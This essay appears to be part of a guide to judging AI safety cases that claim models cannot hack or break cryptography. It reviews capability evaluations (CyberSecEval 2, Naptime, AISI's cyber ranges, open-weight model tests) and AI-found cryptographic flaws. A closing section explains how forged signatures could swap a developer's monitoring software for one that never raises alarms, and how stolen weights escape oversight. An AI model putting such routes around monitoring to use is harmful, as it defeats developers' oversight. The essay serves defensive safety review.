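Suppose a safety case assumes that models are harmless as long as their horizon stays below 128 minutes. Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, has a horizon of 16 minutes, three doublings below that limit. At the November rate, models would reach the limit 24 months after that release, in the autumn of 2027. At the February rate, they would reach it after about 14 months, at about the end of November 2026.

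Both doubling times turned out to be far too long. By May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, under the same token cap. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or nearly five doublings, which should have taken about 23 months even at the faster rate.

AISI could not have foreseen this from the uncertainty it had calculated for its trend. Leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the argument in the example would have seemed valid for at least 12 months. This check measures how well the trend fits past models, but it can't predict whether the next model will follow it. AISI doesn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, so calculating a new expiry date from these two models alone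 would be a mistake.

Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve only 80% of all tasks of this length would still have about a 26% chance of solving all six. A model that solves all six could therefore have a true horizon at 80% reliability that is somewhat shorter or much longer than eight hours, and the suite has no task longer than 12 hours with which to check. The tasks are self-contained, and AISI cautions that they cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires. However, the results of AISI's harder tests are consistent with the suite's results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the toughest of AISI's cyber ranges, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run.

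AISI chose an 80% reliability level to track progress, but an attacker who can keep trying needs much less. A safety case built on the 80% horizon therefore looks stronger than it is. A developer arguing that a model lacks a capability should instead use the horizon at a reliability too low to be useful to the attacker, which might be 1% or lower.

The calculation also starts from a figure that AISI says is too low. If a better scaffold and more tokens doubled Sonnet 4.5's horizon to 32 minutes, the 128-minute threshold would be two doublings away, or about 9 months at the February rate. If they quadrupled the horizon, the threshold would be less than 5 months away.

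The formula describes the best models available at each date, so it suits a claim about a developer's next model or about AI systems in general. A safety case for Sonnet 4.5 alone would go out of date more slowly, because that model won't get better at hacking when newer models do. But people will still find better scaffolds for it, and the price of a long run may fall until more attackers can afford one.

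## Judging a claim that a model cannot find and exploit software flaws

Claims that models can't hack have gone out of date especially fast. In 2024, Meta and Google tested two of the same models on the same security exercises a few months apart. Meta's researchers found that the models did badly, but Google's researchers then got a perfect score from one of them on half of the exercises. AISI has since moved from short exercises to whole simulated networks, and models have now completed the hardest network it has built. A developer who argues that a model can't find and exploit flaws now has to specify which part of an attack the model can't do.

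### Meta's test and Google's rerun

CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models that Meta released in 2024, includes two sets of challenges about memory errors in software. One such error is a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. In the buffer overflow challenges, the model had to use an overflow to make a program print a score that it could never reach in normal use. In the "advanced memory corruption" challenges, the model had to find an input that crashed the program. Meta generated the programs artificially so that models could not have memorised the solutions.

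No model did well. Meta's researchers, quoted by Glazunov and Brand (2024), concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state.

Glazunov and Brand work at Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in software. They liked Meta's scoring, since a program either crashes or doesn't, but thought the test conditions were unrealistically hard. The model received a program's entire source code and could not run the program or correct an answer that was almost right. It also had to reply with only the answer, without writing out any reasoning, so any calculation had to fit into the few forward passes that produced the answer.

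In June 2024 they published results from a scaffold called Naptime. It let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger (a tool for pausing a running program and inspecting its memory). When the model reported success, separate software checked whether it was right. The model made up to 20 separate attempts at each challenge, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

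The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow challenges, where 1.00 means the model fully solved all of them. For runs with several attempts, the best attempt counts.

| Model | Meta's paper | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
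| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's paper. In Naptime, without retraining, it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and reached a perfect score within ten. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt scored far lower, and the successes among them earned only the half marks that the test gave for an answer of about the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

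A safety case based only on Meta's results would have cited a score of 0.05, which seems to leave a very comfortable margin. The example in the previous section allowed for a threefold gain from a better scaffold, but here the score rose 14-fold with one attempt and 20-fold with ten. No sensible margin would have covered that increase, so the developer's only protection would have been noticing that the test conditions were unrealistic.

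### How much of the gain came from Python

The model's weakness at arithmetic, which a Python interpreter can make up for, partly explains this result. Glazunov and Brand say that Python helps with precise calculations, such as converting whole numbers to 32-bit binary, which CyberSecEval 2 sometimes requires. But they changed several things at once and never ran Naptime without Python, so their results can't show how much Python contributed.

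The other changes could each explain part of the gain. Room to reason lets a bare model split a calculation into easy steps. A debugger can make some calculations unnecessary, since the model can read memory instead of working out its contents from the source code. This would help with the weakness that Tong and colleagues found when models had to simulate their own programs. Automatic checking makes repeated attempts useful, because the scaffold can detect which attempt succeeded.

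Access to Python wasn't enough on its own. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same interpreter and the same 20 attempts, but scored 0.21, hardly better than its 0.19 with Meta's prompt. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from such an environment. In a single attempt, it has to request the right source code, write valid Python, run the target program and report the result, which smaller models seldom manage.

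Even so, 0.21 is weak evidence of what GPT-3.5 Turbo could do. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's original prompt stated that the model had to exploit a memory error. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence stating this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. The smaller models had been failing partly because the prompts didn't specify the task.

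Which of the changes helped most doesn't affect whether the system is dangerous, but it would matter a great deal if the developer proposed to make the system safe by withholding code execution. That proposal assumes that Python accounts for most of the gain, and Naptime provides no evidence for this. To test the assumption, a developer would have to run the complete scaffold with and without Python, changing nothing else.

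### What the rerun left open

On the advanced memory corruption challenges, the best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76. Two factors unrelated to the models' skill inflated this gain. Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that makes memory errors crash a program reliably, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that many of the programs contained an unintended and much easier way to cause a crash. With that easier way removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 over 20 attempts in Naptime, compared with 0.32 over 20 attempts with Meta's prompt.

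On these corrected challenges, a single attempt in Naptime was hardly better than one with Meta's prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell slightly. The advantage appeared only with repeated attempts, when scores with Meta's prompt soon stopped rising but scores in Naptime kept going up.

If GPT-4 Turbo had had the same 32% chance of success on every attempt at every challenge, it would have solved practically all of them within 20 attempts. It scored 0.55, so it failed a large share of the challenges repeatedly, and random slips can't explain those failures. More steps per attempt might still have reduced them. On the uncorrected challenges, doubling the steps per attempt to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over 20 attempts from 0.60 to 0.76.

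Glazunov and Brand called the models' new abilities "admittedly rather basic", and their team thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. In these exercises there is always a flaw, and the model can always reach it in the same way. In real security research, much of the work is working out where to look in a large program and what an attacker could control. A developer in mid-2024 could therefore still have argued that models were unable to attack real systems. The argument would have depended on the models' inability to choose targets and plan, which is unrelated to whether a network can calculate exactly.

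### From exercises to simulated networks

AISI's capture-the-flag tasks cover some of the same skills as Meta's challenges, along with reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), attacks on websites, and cryptography. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience needed to solve them. The lowest level suits someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The next, "apprentice", requires one to three years in the field, and the highest requires ten or more.

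Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's task levels closely fit the template by Goemans and colleagues, which requires the developer to show that a system wouldn't raise a data analyst to apprentice level. A model that usually solves expert tasks by itself is two levels above apprentice, so a developer would find it very hard to make this argument for Mythos Preview.

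Even expert tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion combines many steps across several machines. To test whether models can carry out a whole attack, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

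An error rate measured on long multiplication is weak evidence of how far a model will get in a network, partly because a model can often recover from a failed step. A failed command usually produces an error message, and the model can try again. Small errors would add up over a long attack if one failure ended the attempt. In that case, if each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, a model would need about a 96.3% chance at each step to finish three times in ten.

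The same simple formula suggests why success can arrive suddenly. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Under the formula, that requires a success rate of about 98.4% per step, so an improvement of two percentage points per step is enough to double the number of completed attacks. A developer who reports that a model never finished a range should also report how far it got, because a model that regularly completes two thirds of the steps may be one update away from completing them all.

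AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. As AISI pointed out, the failure was therefore poor evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment. It would also have been weak support for a claim that the model couldn't harm a power company. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. When a model fails a test, a reviewer should ask to see where it failed before concluding that it lacks the ability the test is named for.

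These results refute the idea that a language model can't carry out a long technical attack, but they don't show that one could do so against a competent defence. Both ranges had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. The model started with access to the network and was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

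### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next major test, Zero Energy, to remove the most obvious of these objections. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the test with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Most importantly, nobody planted a route for the attacker to find.

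AISI spent five months on the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a fault in the testing infrastructure. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports contrasted that time with the five months of human work, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the test rather than taking it. AISI's result includes no times for human attackers.

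Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of reliability, but a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of such a run. Similarly, even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed twelve times out of twelve, its true success rate could plausibly have been as high as 22%. AISI also notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The costs are low enough to matter for a safety case. The template by Goemans and colleagues describes an attacker with $1,000, which would pay for five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Money would not be much of an obstacle for an attacker with access to the model as AISI tested it.

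AISI was also struck that the models got in by forming and testing hypotheses about the network, and by building or repairing their own tools when they needed them. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. The models had no internet access, so they presumably couldn't download the tools they lacked.

This is a serious problem for the third step of the inability argument, that nothing else in the system supplies exact computation. If the model can write and run programs, it can add a missing tool during the attack, so a developer can't defend that step with a fixed list of tools. After Zero Energy, a developer who removes every known hacking tool from the test environment would be wrong to take the result as a sign of what the model can do without such tools, unless the developer also shows that the model could not make replacements.

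The result also counts against the claim that models can only follow routes planted by human experts. AISI's earlier ranges had planted routes, so a sceptic could explain the model's success on them that way. In Zero Energy, the model had to discover a route that AISI had not intended to exist. There are now 23 counterexamples to the strongest version of the claim, that models cannot find a new way into a network with decent security.

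### What Zero Energy leaves open about defended networks

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. OpenAI added tighter safeguards before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it monitors. These measures matter a great deal for judging the present danger, but they can't support an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. OpenAI doesn't make that argument for these models, and rates both as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level.

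The lack of human defenders is a bigger limit. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody monitored or responded to the alerts. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or caused any damage in a live network. The median times suggest that defenders might have had a chance. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed most of a day, and GPT-6 Astra nearly two days, which is plenty of time for a security team to cut off an intruder if it checks its alerts promptly.

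A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach more of the internal network at the start than AISI had planned, although they had no passwords or other login details. AISI says this was in effect a test of an attacker who had already gained a foothold. The test therefore does not show whether the models could have broken in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

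A developer could try to base an argument on this gap by claiming that the model can't get the first foothold. That claim would need its own evidence, and it would have to cover footholds that the attacker gets in other ways. People often let intruders in by mistake, and OpenAI's testers found in 2023 that GPT-4 could already write realistic messages to trick them into doing so. An attacker could also get in without the model and use it only for the later steps.

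Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, because a larger network gives an attacker more to search through but also has more out-of-date machines and more people who might make a mistake. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a test that a model always passes can't measure how much more the model can do.

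KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as warning that the result is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC also considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic security standards, though it expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks. The badly defended networks matter most for a safety case, because a developer who claims that a model can't help anyone break into a company has to be right about the weakest companies in the stated setting, not just those with a good security team.

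A model may well be unable to defeat active defenders. To do so, it would have to judge which actions will attract attention, respond to people who are responding to it, and perhaps wait. None of this is obviously exact computation, so a developer who argues that a model can't defeat active defenders needs tests with real defenders. Evidence that neural networks are bad at arithmetic can't replace those tests.

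### Tests on real software

Simulated networks can differ from real ones in ways that their designers overlook, so tests on real products provide a useful comparison. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation of the model. Its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware and cover the discovery of zero-days, which are flaws that the maker doesn't know about.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
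|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are probably the best current evidence for an inability argument about hacking, but they support only the narrow claim that GPT-6 Astra did not solve challenges of this difficulty under Irregular's conditions. Weakness at exact computation doesn't explain the zeros, because the same model, with the same means of calculating, solved 39% of the hard challenges. The elite challenges must be harder for some other reason, such as needing an unusual idea or a longer plan, and a better model or scaffold might supply either.

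GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly with difficulty. This could be chance, since there were few challenges. It could also mean that different things are difficult for people and for models, which would undermine the advice by Goemans and colleagues to test at least the easiest kinds of attack. A developer who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on Irregular's easy challenges would have seen a success rate of 14%, slightly below its rate on the hard ones.

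Irregular also tested the two models on complete attack scenarios, where the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On a set of 22 shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once. One of the set's three subjects is evasion, or getting past defences, so the model must have solved some evasion challenges unless there were only one or two. This is a first indication of how it might do against a defended network, but a short evasion exercise is far easier than staying hidden from a security team for 15 hours.

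Scores can also depend on the age of the flaws. ExploitBench measures whether a model can write a complete, working exploit for a flaw that the testers have pointed out. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the original test but 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The recent flaws may be harder. The model may also have seen many of the older ones in its training data, along with discussion of how they worked. If so, the lower figure is a better guide to how it would do with an unfamiliar flaw.

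Putting only the 39% into a safety case would be fair for a claim about new flaws but misleading for a claim about harm in general, because many organisations are slow to install security updates. If an attacker's target is still running old software, it makes no difference whether the model worked out the exploit or remembered it.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI can respond to a result like Zero Energy by restricting access and monitoring users. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, gives up most of these options. Anyone can then run the model on a private computer, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The safety case for an open-weight model therefore relies much more on an inability argument, so weaknesses in that argument matter more.

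AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed models. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was never among the best models at hacking. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

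GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The cause matters to anyone who wants to cite the failure, because if only one step was too hard, a person with the right skill could do it and hand the rest back to the model. A scaffold with better memory might help if the model lost track of its plan, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. AISI didn't optimise its set-up for these models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

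The open models were also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro more than 800 times. AISI gave each model about ten runs, enough to compare the models but too few to reliably detect an event that happens once in several hundred attempts.

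If the lag of four to seven months continued, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. The NCSC expects comparable abilities to reach open models during 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements can't predict this, because neither of the open models had yet repeated the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Still, a developer preparing to publish a model's weights in 2027 should not assume that the model will fail where GLM-5.2 did. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have already had to extend their testing to a newer open model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

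Attackers already use AI models to exploit known flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a clear increase in AI-driven attacks since September 2026. The attackers use scaffolds that security professionals built for authorised testing, often with cheap open models. In the NCSC's words, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the tools give attackers no ability they couldn't have had before. But the attacks are now faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper. Even if a developer proved that a model will never discover an unknown flaw, people could still use it for any of these attacks.

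## Judging a claim that a model cannot break cryptography

The claim that a model can't break cryptography became much harder to defend in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A developer who has stopped claiming that a model can't hack might still make this claim, because the computation premise looks most convincing when the dangerous task is breaking encryption. Much of hacking is reading code and trying things out, but a cipher is all arithmetic, and one wrong digit ruins the result.

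### Three abilities in one claim

Cryptanalysis is the work of defeating a cipher, or another cryptographic scheme, without having its secret key. A claim that a model can't do it usually runs together three abilities:

- carrying out a cipher's arithmetic unaided, with the bare model working through the steps in text
- running known methods through code, with the model writing a program for a published technique and a computer doing the calculation
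- finding new weaknesses in the mathematics, which make a scheme easier to break than anyone had realised.

Inexact calculation directly limits only the arithmetic a model does without tools. AES with a 128-bit key encrypts each 16-byte block of a message in ten rounds, or very roughly a thousand small steps. A model without tools may well make a mistake somewhere, and one early mistake changes about half the bits of the output, which makes the result useless. But a model that made no mistakes would only be doing what every phone does when it encrypts a message, and would be no closer to finding a key it didn't have.

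A model that can run code doesn't need to be good at exact computation to use known methods. The *AICrypto* question that two models got wrong, about remainders on division by 67, has only 67 possible answers, and a program of two or three lines can try them all. The model still has to pick a suitable method and program it correctly, and the method has to finish in a reasonable time. Nobody has published a practical method against full AES, so the ability to run known attacks is dangerous mainly where the encryption is old, the keys are short or somebody has used a good cipher badly.

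Finding a new weakness in encryption is mathematical research. Public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, depends on certain problems being hard to solve, but nobody has proved that they are. People trust it because experts have tried to break it and failed, much as an inability argument relies on a model having failed its tests. Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) that AI might overturn the assumption that these problems are hard. Calculation helps a researcher try out ideas on small examples, but a computer can do that part.

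Besides flaws in algorithms, a model may find bugs in the code around them, as CryptoScope did. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found such bugs in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption, before it found any flaw in an algorithm. A developer who claims that a model can't break cryptography should therefore state whether the claim covers these bugs. If it does, the evidence that models can find software flaws already counts against it.

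### What the benchmarks test

The benchmark that Mothukuri and Parizi rely on uses classical ciphers. Solving one requires knowing a method and applying it carefully letter by letter, so a low score could reflect a weakness in either. Agents did better on *CryptanalysisBench*, where they could run code, but the two benchmarks don't give the same models the same problems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of running code. Tong and colleagues isolated that effect, but on general algorithmic problems.

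A developer could run a similar comparison on ciphers. If the model scores much higher with an interpreter, it probably already knew the methods, and its failures without tools were mostly slips that an attacker could avoid.

This comparison wouldn't test whether a model can find new weaknesses, because a benchmark needs problems with known answers. Failure to break a full-strength cipher isn't informative either, because the cipher may be secure. Cryptographers avoid this problem by attacking weakened versions, such as AES with fewer rounds. A developer could report how many rounds a model can break and how much work the attack takes, then compare this with the best published attack. A model may have memorised published attacks, so beating them would be the clearest sign that it can find new weaknesses.

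### Two discoveries in July

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two cryptographic results from its model Mythos Preview, neither of which affects any system in use. The first is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, used to prove who produced a message or program. HAWK is a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovers the secret key of HAWK-256, a version set as a challenge, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The second result makes an existing attack on seven of AES's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack still needs an impractical amount of data.

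Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* that the HAWK result took 60 hours and that each discovery cost about $100,000. The model did most of the research, while people directed it and verified the results. An ordinary server did the exact arithmetic when the attack ran, so the network's own arithmetic errors were not an obstacle at that stage.

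Finding an attack can also cost far more than using it. Running the HAWK attack once takes about 355 core-hours, or about $18 at an assumed five cents per core-hour. The attacker with $1,000 in the template by Goemans and colleagues couldn't have paid for the discovery, but could afford to use the attack once somebody else had published or sold it. A safety case that considers each attacker's budget separately would miss this.

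### Discovering an algorithm and executing one

Multiplication shows that discovering an algorithm and executing it can be very different abilities. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers. For two million-digit numbers, the school method takes a trillion single-digit products, while n log n is only about 20 million. David Harvey, who found an n log n method with Joris van der Hoeven in 2019, writes in a note on the new algorithm that mathematicians widely believed this bound was the best possible.

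To discover such an algorithm, a model has to devise a procedure and work out how the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers. This involves hardly any multiplication of actual numbers. Even OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got a thousand-digit sum wrong in Mohsenvand's tests. It may not be the model that found the algorithms, but a model could make that mistake and also find them, just as a mathematician can prove a theorem about long division and still make mistakes when dividing.

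A discovery may also be useless in practice. The speed guarantee for the 2019 method, as published, applies only to numbers with more than 2^(1729¹²) binary digits, far more than any computer could store. A faster way to multiply also doesn't by itself break a cipher, since it would speed up encryption as well as attacks. Still, a reviewer should not accept a model's arithmetic mistakes as evidence that it couldn't discover a weakness in a cipher.

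### The findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing one product's code would not remove them. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings also don't affect the newer post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

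The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, said in a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the NSA also briefed Britain's NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected schemes.

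Anthropic and OpenAI say that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. One paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of those standards, while the other three support the security of lattice schemes. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

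On 3 December NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement seems to refer only to the lattice papers. The public assurance that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect the standards therefore comes mainly from the two companies, although the NSA still recommends the standards, which is consistent with that assurance.

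The December findings are strong evidence against any general claim that AI can't help find new weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. They don't rule out the same claim about a particular, weaker model. They also don't show how much exact computation matters, because the companies are withholding their methods. We don't know how often the models ran code, if at all, or how much the researchers contributed. The findings therefore don't support a developer's claim that blocking code execution would have prevented the discoveries, or prove a critic's claim that a model can do such work without running code.

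### Replacing the old schemes

The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight companies that backed the government's efforts the same day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier.

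Governments had been working to slower timetables. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order from June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. In its new guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites and software publishers use widely. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has broken them, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a list of the affected schemes.

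Moving to new schemes carries its own risk, because experts have had less time to find flaws in them, and the HAWK result shows that AI can find flaws in new designs too. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) says the NSA's advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an organisation's readiness is now measured by how easily it can change its algorithms, not by its faith in any single one.

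### Should the research continue?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks cryptographic schemes earn trust by withstanding determined attempts to break them. She also argues that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries within one country or a few AI companies, so a slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject.

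The NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to two unnamed people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Soghoian, summarising a Reuters report, writes that the agency has already shut down such research at the labs and proposed rules for any that continues. Researchers would need security clearances, and the agency would see findings first. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

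Goldwasser's argument is most persuasive when a replacement is ready and organisations can adopt it quickly. If the switch takes years, someone could also steal an early discovery before defenders have finished. That risk justifies strict security around the findings, and both companies say they have restricted access. It is a weaker reason to stop looking for flaws, because others may find the same ones without telling anyone.

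A ban on this research would also make inability arguments harder to support. If a developer isn't allowed to test whether a model can find new weaknesses, it has no good basis for claiming that the model can't. Similarly, outside reviewers can't assess the evidence if it is kept secret.

### Safeguards that depend on encryption

Many safeguards also work only if the encryption behind them is sound, and safety cases often leave this assumption unstated.

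One example is the protection of model weights. A claim that only approved users can reach a dangerous model depends on keeping its weights secret, because a thief could run the model without any monitoring or usage limits. The developer may encrypt the weights in storage and in transit between data centres. If an attacker intercepts a copy and can decrypt it, none of the safeguards on the developer's servers will apply to that copy.

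Signed software is another example. Before a server runs a program, it can check a digital signature to confirm that the program came from the developer and that nobody has altered it. If an attacker could forge signatures, the server might accept a version of the monitoring software that never raises an alarm. Any evidence in the safety case that the original monitor catches misuse wouldn't apply to the replacement.

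The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Suppose somebody copies a developer's encrypted model weights in 2026, the developer changes its encryption in 2027, and the thief learns how to break the old scheme in 2028. The new encryption doesn't protect the stolen copy, and the developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen password.

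A forged signature, by contrast, works only while servers still accept the old scheme. If the developer switches all its servers before anyone can forge signatures, the old scheme's weakness no longer matters for new software. Switching may be difficult where hardware checks the signatures, and the NSA warns that organisations which buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may face costly replacements.

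The affected schemes are secret, so outsiders can't tell which safeguards, if any, the December findings weaken. A reviewer can still ask which scheme protects each safeguard, how long the data it protects must stay secret, and how quickly the developer could replace the scheme.

### One discovery, two failures

A safety case that combines an inability argument with safeguards can survive a flaw in either one, as long as the flaw doesn't defeat both. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't break cryptography and that signed monitoring software on its servers would catch misuse anyway. A reviewer gives each claim a 10% chance of being wrong. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

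Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model can find a practical way to forge the signatures on the monitoring software. That one discovery would refute the inability claim and also let somebody replace the monitor. The chance that both claims are wrong is then

d + (1 − d) × r²,

where d is the 5% chance of the shared discovery and r is the chance that each claim is wrong for some other reason. For each claim to have the same 10% chance of being wrong as before, r has to be about 5.3%. The result is also about 5.3%, more than five times the reviewer's original estimate, although neither claim has become less likely to be true on its own.

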